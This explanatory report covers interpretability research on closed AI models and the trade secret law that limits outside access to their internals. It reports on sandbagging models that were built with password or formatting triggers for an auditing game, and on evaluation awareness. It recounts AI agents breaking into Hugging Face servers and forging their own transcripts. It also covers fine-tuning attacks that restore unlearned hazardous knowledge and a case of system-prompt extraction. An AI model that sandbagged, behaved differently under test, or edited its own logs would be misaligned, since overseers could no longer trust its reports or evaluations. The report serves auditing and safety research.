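# Trade secrets in AI models and independent interpretability research

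## What are model internals, and who can see them?

Interpretability research is the study of what an AI model computes between its input and its output. The language models behind chatbots and coding assistants each consist of a very large set of numbers and a procedure for combining them. Users see the text a model produces, while interpretability researchers study the numbers, which they call the model's internals, to explain why it produced that text and to predict what it will do in untested situations.

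Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the internals of their leading models on company servers and guard them as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. A chemist who doubts a drug can buy some and analyze it, but a researcher who pays to use one of these models receives only its answers. A law or policy can help that researcher by requiring the company to open the model, or by stopping the company from punishing work the researcher can already do. These two approaches are easy to confuse but have very different effects.

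### One prompt, step by step

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave the prompt "The truth is the" to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights.

A model's weights are numbers that start out random. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and after that they stay the same for every user and prompt. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta lets people download that file, so Llama is an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and offers the model through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send prompts and receive replies.

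Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Llama 3.1 8B passes these lists through 32 layers in turn. Each layer combines the lists with its own weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens and produces new lists for the next layer. These intermediate values, called activations, exist only while the model runs, and they depend on the prompt. Replacing "truth" with "sky" in the prompt changes the activations but not the weights. Printed out, the activations would be pages of decimals, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) calls them opaque to a human reader.

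From the activations of the final layer the model computes one score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens it could write next. These scores are the logits. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Someone using a chat window sees the token it picked and none of the other scores.

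A gradient measures, for each weight or activation, how fast a chosen result would change if that number changed slightly. Training uses the gradients of the model's error to adjust the weights. A researcher might instead take the gradient of the logit for "truth" with respect to the activations in one layer, to find which of those several thousand numbers the answer depends on most.

### What researchers do with the numbers

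The simplest way to read activations is with a probe, a small model that takes a larger model's internal values as input and estimates some property, such as whether a reply is a lie. To build a lie-detecting probe, a researcher collects replies known to be honest or false, saves the activations behind each, and fits a formula such as p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w and b are the numbers to learn, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher then tests the formula on new replies. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, fitted lie-detecting probes to four language models of 24 to 72 billion weights. They gave the probes first the reply text, then the word probabilities, then one hidden layer after another, working back from the output. Their largest lie-detecting probe had about 30,000 parameters, and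 fitting a probe that small takes so little compute that getting the activations is the harder part.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change an activation and observe the effect on the output. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons (single activations) in a middle layer to the value 10 at the last token of "The truth is the" and let the remaining layers run as usual. The model then produced "lie" instead of "truth". Those neurons can therefore change the answer, but it is less certain that they do so in ordinary use, since they may rarely reach 10 on their own.

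Researchers trace a computation by both reading activations and changing them. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* describes how they break activations down into "features", which represent concepts, and work out how features combine into "circuits", which carry out a procedure. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Researchers follow which features in early layers raise which features in later ones, and check the links by switching features off. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so its optimism about where this leads warrants some skepticism, but its description of the method is standard.

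### What needs the weights and what does not

A researcher can do all of this without holding the weights. Someone else's computer can run the model, pause at the right layer and return or overwrite the values there. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, works this way. The researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, software converts it into a list of operations, and NDIF's server carries them out inside a model it has already loaded. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving. The system also handles gradients and changes to the weights.

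| Operation | What the researcher needs | Own copy of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Question the model | Text in, text out | No |
| Measure how sure it is of a word | Logits, or probabilities computed from them | No |
| Fit a probe | Activations | No |
| Test a cause | Power to overwrite activations during a run | No |
| Find the most influential values | Gradients | No |
| Trace a circuit | Activations in bulk, edits, usually gradients | No, if the host runs the researcher's code beside the model |
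| Study the weights directly | The weights | Yes, or a host that runs code on them |
| Repeat an experiment after the host withdraws the model | The weights | Yes |

NDIF serves open-weight models, which have no secret weights to protect, but its mechanism doesn't require the weights to be public. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the developer of a closed model could offer deep access through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers.

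*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that hosting a private copy of a model guarantees access to the same version with no outside dependencies. It estimates, as of early 2025, that running the largest Llama 3.1 takes at least eight H100 chips at about $25,000 each, even with the weights rounded to half their original precision. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Much more capable open-weight models were available by then, and costs and engineering help to explain why many papers didn't use them.

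### Black, grey and white boxes

Researchers sort access into three kinds. Black-box access lets a person send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as logits or selected activations. White-box access lets a person see and change all the internals.

Definitions of white-box access differ. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study that Google funded, include access to the weights themselves, training data and internal documents. For Charnock and colleagues, researchers have white-box access if they can read and change activations, obtain gradients and retrain the model toward a goal they choose. Under that definition, a company could grant white-box access through an interface, without releasing a copy of the model.

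Some companies let customers change a closed model's weights without seeing them. Customers do this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Hurel and colleagues therefore list reading internals and writing to them as separate kinds of access.

### Who has which access today

Anyone with the hardware has white-box access to an open-weight model. For a closed model, the public has black-box access through a chat window. Companies have at various times also offered paying developers fine-tuning, the probabilities of output tokens, and control over how the software picks tokens. Commercial APIs do not supply activations or gradients, which is partly why Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built their system.

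Outside evaluators, the organizations that companies invite to test their models, have mostly had black-box access too. They may receive an unreleased version of a model, or one without its refusals, but they see only the text it produces. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

Companies have since let some evaluators into their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the early visits. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The investigators could not query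 the model involved.

The chief executives of both companies then promised "employee-like" access, which includes internals only if the relevant employees work with them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the program much more restrictive than the promise.

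Goodfire's part comes closest to independent interpretability research on a closed model. Its researchers will "analyze model internals", according to the OpenAI announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire will publish findings, but the main audience is OpenAI's own research staff. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. That seems fair, because OpenAI chose the partner and the stated purpose includes debugging OpenAI's training runs.

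Government institutes get more access than the public does. Britain's AI Security Institute says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving British and American government testers versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected. An unprotected version is valuable because it lets testers see what the model writes without a filter, but they are still studying outputs. This access is also voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for British testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

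The companies' own researchers do have white-box access. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that translates activations into sentences, and used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They found signs in the activations that the model was treating a situation as a test when its text gave no hint of it. They published their code, along with trained versions of the tool for popular open models, so outsiders can repeat the method on open models but not on Opus 4.6.

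### Four obstacles, three of them legal

Suppose an independent researcher wants the activations that a closed model produces for the prompt "The truth is the". The most basic obstacle, which no statute created, is that the company has the only copy of the weights and its server returns text rather than activations.

If information meets the legal test for a trade secret, the law forbids outsiders to acquire, use or disclose it by improper means such as theft or breach of confidence. Trade secret law does not forbid the owner to share it, so a company that cites trade secrets when refusing access is choosing to refuse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers.

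Customers also accept a contract, the terms of service, that limits what they may do with the model, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. Finally, anti-circumvention rules, such as Section 1201 of US copyright law, forbid bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work.

If a legislature exempted a researcher from trade secret law, the contract and the anti-circumvention rule, the researcher could run tests that are now forbidden and publish the results without fear of a claim under any of the three. But the server would still return only text, so the researcher still couldn't see the model's internals.

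To get the activations, a researcher needs either the company's permission or a right of access, which obliges the company to supply the internals or run the experiment. Protection from liability only removes a penalty for using access the researcher already has. Brundage and colleagues ask separately for auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information and for "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research.

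Goodfire has OpenAI's permission, not a right or a protection, and OpenAI could have refused. A researcher who has downloaded Llama already has full access and needs at most protection, for instance against a claim under the license. Someone who found the leaked weights of a closed model could run every experiment in the table, but might face a misappropriation claim for running any of them.

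## What does access to internals reveal that questioning a model does not?

Researchers have compared questioning a model with reading or changing its internals. Changing the weights exposed much that questioning missed, while reading activations gave more mixed results. Questioning is cheap, anyone with an account can do it, and it examines the product that customers use. If researchers could also learn all they need from it, the obstacles above would matter little.

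### The argument against black-box audits

In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading closed models had little more than black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such audits cannot support strong conclusions. The main problem is the number of possible inputs. Llama 3.1's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 prompts of 20 tokens, and an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them. The auditor can therefore prove that a fault exists by finding one bad answer, but cannot rule out faults that the tests missed.

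Chat products often wrap the model in filters that block some inputs and outputs, so an auditor who gets a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or a filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match the reasoning behind its answer.

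Casper and colleagues illustrate what internals could add with a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. A black-box auditor would compare the answers given to users who call themselves liberal or conservative. With access to activations, the auditor could check whether a probe can tell the two kinds of user apart. If it could not, that would be stronger evidence against sycophancy than any set of sample answers. But the probe would seldom fail, because a model that has just processed the words "I am a conservative" will almost certainly carry that fact in its activations, whether or not it panders.

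When Google lobbied on the EU's AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing more carefully, as the minimum for an informative audit. The same test works on any model, and auditors can try new inputs whenever they like. The results also show how the system would behave in practice, but only if the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in ordinary use, which is no longer a safe assumption.

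Casper and colleagues drew on other people's experiments and did not run their own experiment comparing the two kinds of access, though two of them later helped run one.

### Knowledge that prompts could not bring back

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model to try to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model from another group, for a total of 65 models.

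To score a method, they compared the biology it removed with the general ability it damaged:

score = [(B − B′) − (U − U′)] / (B − B_chance)

Here B and U are the original model's results on a biology exam and on general tests, B′ and U′ are the results after unlearning, and B_chance is the biology score expected from guessing. A perfect method scores 1. The best method, representation rerouting, scored 0.96. It cut the biology result from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing, and lowered general ability by only about one point.

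The researchers then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five searched for text to add to the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. Against representation rerouting, the best prompt raised the exam result from 26% to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An auditor who could only write prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

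On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Britain's AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack it had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the models. The fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single update raised the exam score by more than 25 points, so the models were probably not learning the biology from scratch. One method resisted fine-tuning but left the model barely able to write fluent text.

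As a comparison between kinds of access, the experiment favored prompting, because two of the five prompt searches used gradients, which a black-box auditor doesn't have.

How much the result matters depends on who might attack the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so 66% is a realistic measure of what an attacker could extract from it. Customers of a closed model can't change its weights unless the company sells fine-tuning or the weights leak, so 28% may be more realistic for them. Che and colleagues see fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what some undiscovered prompt might achieve. Using tampering results also modestly improved their predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. All their models derive from one small Llama model. They ran a similar experiment on nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one to comply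 with them. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but they found no reliable correlation between the two.

### Catching models that underperform on purpose

A model might also do badly on a test that it could pass. Researchers call this sandbagging, and it matters because companies choose safeguards partly based on tests for dangerous capabilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) held a contest to see whether auditors could detect it. They adapted an auditing game that Samuel Marks and others had published earlier that year, adding models that weren't sandbagging but were built to look as if they were.

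A red team of three or four people prepared five models from open weights. A blue team of the same size had to decide which ones were sandbagging, and on which tests. The blue team received the weights and the test transcripts but no information about training.

Cedar, a model with 70 billion weights, imitated a much weaker one unless the prompt began with a password. Oak sandbagged only on hacking puzzles. It did badly when the prompt indented the description of its tools by the usual four spaces, but performed normally with a two-space indent. Baobab did not sandbag but overused double negatives, which the red team had seen trigger lie-detecting probes. Maple did not sandbag either, but sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic. Yew was a small Llama model padded with layers that do nothing, so it looked like a larger model that performed oddly badly.

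In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and run probes. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table gives the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
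| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than chance. After the first phase it reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Even its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because it was most suspicious of a general reasoning test on which Oak wasn't sandbagging.

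Most of the early mistakes came from black-box methods. Cedar's wrong answers looked just like those of the weaker model it imitated, so the transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Changing the prompt was no more reliable, because unrelated text sometimes raised an innocent model's score as much as a sandbagger's. These methods had worked fairly well in an easier trial game, where the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and cleared all three innocent models.

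The probes did better. The blue team built them by telling each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character and looking for the difference in its activations. Cedar's readings were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. This was good evidence against Cedar, the one model the team recommended for release, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on it.

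The team had reasons to doubt its probes. Double negatives triggered the probes on Baobab and Oak, which the team noticed but had no clean way to correct for. The probes on Oak gave no higher readings when the model was sandbagging than when it was not. Maple looked deceptive only because the team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, and a larger set removed the effect. The rules also barred the red team from training its models against probes, though not against black-box methods, and a dishonest developer would not face that restriction.

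Fine-tuning finally exposed Cedar. The blue team trained it on one correct answer to a test question, and its results on that test rose sharply. The team had no time to try this with hacking puzzles, but Taylor and colleagues later found that one example would have raised Oak's result on them by 35 points. The correct indent raised it by only 13, so training can add ability as well as uncover it, which is also why the method produces false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on a science exam after the same training, and the team continued to suspect it.

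The contest included only ten models across both games and a single blue team, so it can't establish error rates for any method. Sandbagging that arises by accident in training may also look different from sandbagging a red team installs with a password. After the game, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders and found some suspicious features, but no strong evidence that the method would have let the blue team win.

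The most useful method changed the weights without requiring anyone to see them. A company could offer it to outside auditors through a fine-tuning service like those some companies already sell, if the service allowed training on the relevant tests. Auditors would also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the blue team ran out of time even with 240 person-hours.

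### How far the tools can be trusted

Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical safety problems on which it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Its team had long sought a full account of the mechanisms inside a model, but this has proved difficult. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 18 months, and it doesn't yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. These researchers already have white-box access to their companies' models, so access alone would not give outsiders a dependable way to certify a model as safe.

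Lindsey doesn't conclude that questioning is enough. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing down the steps, and Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable of this than its earlier models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's activations, even imperfectly, becomes more valuable as its written reasoning becomes less informative.

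Written evidence can also be false. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post that quotes METR's report, reports that the AI agents had looked into ways to edit or delete their own transcripts. METR found successful forgeries, all of them small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better ones it had missed.

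Activations might have offered a check on the transcripts, but OpenAI said the main model was unavailable even to its own researchers. The tools might also have been inadequate. Henry quotes the Google DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including long chains of reasoning and agents' actions in complex environments.

### A figure that outsiders cannot check

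Companies now cite evidence from internals in system cards, the documents in which they report tests of a new model. Readers have to take this evidence on trust. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and three days later *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examined a figure from its system card.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for it in transcripts from its automated behavioral audits. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If a model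 acts differently when it detects a test, the test is weaker evidence of how the model will act elsewhere, and this is as true of black-box tests as of any others.

Outsiders can investigate some of a model's test awareness by questioning it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable, which has extra safeguards, is open to everyone. Anyone can question Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and count how often it writes that it suspects a test. But that count would miss any awareness that doesn't appear in the text, which Anthropic's tools were meant to detect.

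Outsiders can't check whether the activations behind those transcripts contained awareness of a test. The double negatives in the sandbagging game show that a trivial habit can produce a false reading. Outsiders also can't check whether any such awareness changed the model's behavior, since the judge may have connected it to a choice the model would have made anyway. To find out, a researcher would have to suppress the awareness in the activations and rerun the task.

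The seven-point rise since Opus 5.5 is equally hard to interpret from outside. It could come from a real difference between the models, or from a change in the tools, the transcripts or the judge. A researcher could separate these explanations by running one fixed version of the procedure on both models.

cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how far evaluation awareness changed the behavior of Mythos 5.2, or in which direction. Anthropic could fix that by publishing more, but nobody outside would be able to repeat the measurement. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication needs lasting access to the same version of a model, and that such access also prevents developers from reporting only their best runs. Anthropic has little motive to exaggerate a result that weakens confidence in its own tests, so the 43% is probably an honest figure.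 A reassuring figure from the same procedure would deserve more suspicion, and outsiders would be no better able to check it.

### What open-weight models can stand in for

Researchers who can't inspect the internals of Mythos 5.2 can download models that are not far behind it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the benchmark scores of the best open-weight models. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models could be further behind those.

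A lag of a few months rules out few research questions. But the models that researchers examine internally are often much smaller than the best ones available. Che and colleagues used a model with eight billion weights. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a new tool with a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, whose name indicates 27 billion weights.

The J++ lens translates activations from the middle of a model into words. It uses Jacobians, which are tables of gradients showing how strongly each number in one part of a computation affects each number in another. An earlier version averaged these tables over many token positions with equal weight, so noisy positions distorted the average. The J++ lens first sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and makes a separate table for each cluster. It then combines the tables using learned weights, which mainly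 discard the clusters that give poor readings.

In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the new lens was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, although they present the work as preliminary. They have released the code and the finished lenses, so outsiders can use them on an open model, as they can with the activation translator from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Researchers without the hardware for this can use NDIF.

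With such tools, researchers can answer general questions about language models, such as whether unlearning removes knowledge or only makes it harder to reach, and whether lie-detecting probes react to double negatives. Che et al. and Taylor et al. both released models from their experiments, so skeptics can download them and repeat the tests. Researchers can also use other open models to test whether the answers change with a model's size or design.

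Measuring one model can't settle a claim about a particular closed model. For example, measuring Kimi K3.1 Pro would not show whether Mythos 5.2 recognized tests as often as Anthropic says, because that depends on Mythos 5.2's own weights. Two models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in other ways because their developers trained them differently. Even among the four Claude models that cheema lists, the share of transcripts showing evaluation awareness ranges from 32% to 43%.

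Work on open models can still give reasons to doubt a claim about a closed one. If a type of probe gives wrong results on every open model researchers try, a company that relies on that type should show that its own probe doesn't. Some discoveries also carry over directly to closed models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's internals to design a prompt, then trying it on the closed model. The researchers could tell from the reply whether the attack worked, but not whether the closed model's activations matched the open model's.

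## When are weights and activations trade secrets?

AI companies could patent some of what goes into a model, but patent offices can publish an application within 18 months. Secrecy is easier to maintain than a patent and can last longer. For reasons like these, Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a law blog post, finds that secrecy tends to suit algorithms, training data, architecture and weights better than patents do. But trade secrets give companies weaker protection. The holder of a trade secret can act only against people who acquire, use or disclose it wrongfully, while a patent holder can also stop people who came up with the invention themselves from using it.

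### The test in American and European law

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. Its definition of a trade secret, in *18 USC 1839*, covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information, including formulas, programs and codes. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets rules that member states must write into national law. Under either law, information must meet three conditions to be a trade secret.

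| Condition | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Other people who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means | People who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it, as a whole or in its exact combination of parts |
| Value | The information has actual or potential economic value because of that secrecy | The information has commercial value because it is secret |
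| Protection | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret |

Protection can be reasonable even if it has gaps. Compulife, which sells software for comparing life insurance prices, guarded its price database with encryption and licenses. A competitor still got access, partly by sending a misleading email, and one licensee didn't sign a license until long afterwards. The Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, nevertheless treated the database as a trade secret. An AI company therefore doesn't lose its rights merely because it shares information with a few outsiders, or because one of them tricks it.

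### Weights, architecture, activations and findings

The weights of a closed model easily meet all three conditions. Competitors don't have them, anyone with the file could run the model without paying to train it, and the company keeps the file on guarded servers. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) concludes that the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" the American test. Written Description more cautiously calls them potential trade secrets. Publishing the file ends the protection, so Meta has no trade secret in the Llama weights that anyone can download, though it may still have rights under its license.

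A model's architecture is its design, including the number of layers and how each layer combines the numbers it receives. Researchers have published most of the components, but an unpublished combination of them can still qualify as a trade secret, as the European definition makes explicit. The company's claim is weaker for a single detail that outsiders can work out easily. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats what people can "readily ascertain" from an AI system by proper means as an open question. If customers could easily calculate one of a model's dimensions from the logits an API returned, the company might have no trade secret in that number.

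Whether activations are trade secrets is still a hypothetical question, because commercial APIs don't return them. If a company did give a customer the several thousand activations that one layer produced for one prompt, its claim to secrecy would depend largely on the terms attached, since it would have disclosed the numbers itself. According to Written Description, courts give considerable weight to passwords and to terms of use that restrict customers. But some courts have held that a company forfeits secrecy in software features that any user can plainly see if it releases them without a confidentiality clause.

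The number of activations would matter too. A competitor could learn almost nothing from one list of activations, but might use millions of them to help train an imitation. In the Compulife litigation, the Eleventh Circuit accepted that a whole database could be a trade secret even if the individual prices, which anyone could look up, were not. By the same reasoning, unless a contract forbade it, a researcher could probably publish a chart of a few hundred activations without disclosing anything protected. Publishing a complete archive would be harder to defend.

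Findings about behavior are usually the weakest candidates for trade secret protection. If a model flatters its users, anyone with an account can discover that, so it isn't secret. A finding that appears only in the activations, such as a sign that the model recognizes a test without mentioning it in its output, could stay secret until someone publishes it. In the United States, the company would also have to show that the finding had economic value because others didn't know it. A method for removing the test awareness might qualify, since competitors could use it, but a merely embarrassing fact would be less likely to.

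European companies might have slightly more room to argue. A recital in the European Union directive (a passage that explains its purpose) treats information as commercially valuable if, for example, its unlawful disclosure is likely to undermine the holder's business or financial interests. A company could argue that bad publicity undermines those interests. But the definition still requires the value to come from secrecy, and a court might doubt that the directive exists to protect the value of hiding a fault from customers.

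### Wrongful and lawful ways to learn a secret

To recover damages from someone who learned its trade secret, a company must prove that the person misappropriated it. Under the U.S. Code (2021), misappropriation includes acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage or persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. It also includes using or disclosing a secret without consent after receiving it under a duty of confidence or from someone who had such a duty.

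The European rules are similar. They forbid unauthorized copying of files that contain the secret "or from which the trade secret can be deduced". That wording could cover stolen activations if someone could reconstruct part of a model from them. The rules also apply to people who had no part in the original wrongdoing but knew, or should have known, that the secret came from someone using or disclosing it unlawfully.

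Both systems allow independent discovery. If researchers at two companies separately find the same way to train a model, neither company can stop the other from using it. Both systems also allow reverse engineering in principle. Under the European Union directive, a person may learn a secret by observing, studying, taking apart or testing a product that is on the market or lawfully in that person's possession. A contract may restrict this, although other laws can limit such contracts.

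These rules fit a machine that a buyer can take home and dismantle better than a model that stays on its owner's server. Tishler discusses this problem in the case of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A competitor that pays for an account and studies the replies resembles a buyer testing a product, but it may also be extracting abilities that the developer deliberately withheld by selling answers instead of the model. Tishler considers it an open question whether violating a ban in the terms of service turns lawful reverse engineering into misappropriation, and as of May 2026 knew of no published decision that directly addressed it.

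Interpretability researchers have a better argument against a trade secret claim than distillers do. A distiller wants the teacher model's abilities, which the developer paid to develop. Someone who measures how often a model panders to its users gets only a description of the model, which could not replace it.

### When automated questions become improper

American courts have said more about automated data collection than about AI. Compulife's competitors used a bot to request prices from its public website. Tishler reports that the bot gathered more than 43 million quotes in four days, a job that would have taken a person thousands of hours. The trial judge ruled for the competitors. Stanford's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2020) records that the appeals court set aside that judgment and sent the case back for new findings. The appeals court reasoned that public access to each price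 didn't automatically make it proper to take so many.

After a second trial, the judge found the competitors liable, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld that finding in August 2024. The court compared their conduct with that of photographers in an older case who had flown over a factory to learn its secrets. The judges explained that means can be improper even if no other law forbids them. They also stressed that this kind of automated collection, called scraping, "may be perfectly legitimate". It was improper here because the competitors used deception, copying the order of Compulife's code so that its server would answer their requests.

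The court also considered what the competitors gained. They took between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, displayed quotes from the software on their own website, and became a competitive threat as Compulife's revenue fell. A researcher who runs an automated test on a chatbot may also send a very large number of prompts, but doesn't end up with a rival product. The decision binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, so a judge in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could rule differently.

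OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, tried to apply trade secret law to prompts. In February 2025 it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, over attempts to obtain its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's question. In its complaint, OpenEvidence quoted messages such as one that asked about an antibiotic and then requested the model's "pr0mpt", spelled with a zero. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reported that the company also accused Pathway of stealing medical credentials to get into the tool.

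Pathway (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that OpenEvidence had neither identified a trade secret nor described any misappropriation. The dispute was partly about how well the system prompt was protected. OpenEvidence called the prompt one of its "crown jewels", but, as Chambers observes, it could not easily keep the prompt secret. A model needs its system prompt as input to follow it, and may then repeat it to a user. Weights are easier to protect because ordinary replies don't contain them.

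The court never resolved the argument. Doximity, another medical technology company, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence had filed similar suits against Doximity and a third company, Veracity Health. It settled with Veracity that autumn (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025) and with Doximity a year later (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026). These cases therefore give researchers no verdict on whether coaxing a model into revealing its instructions counts as product testing or theft.

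### Publishing in the public interest

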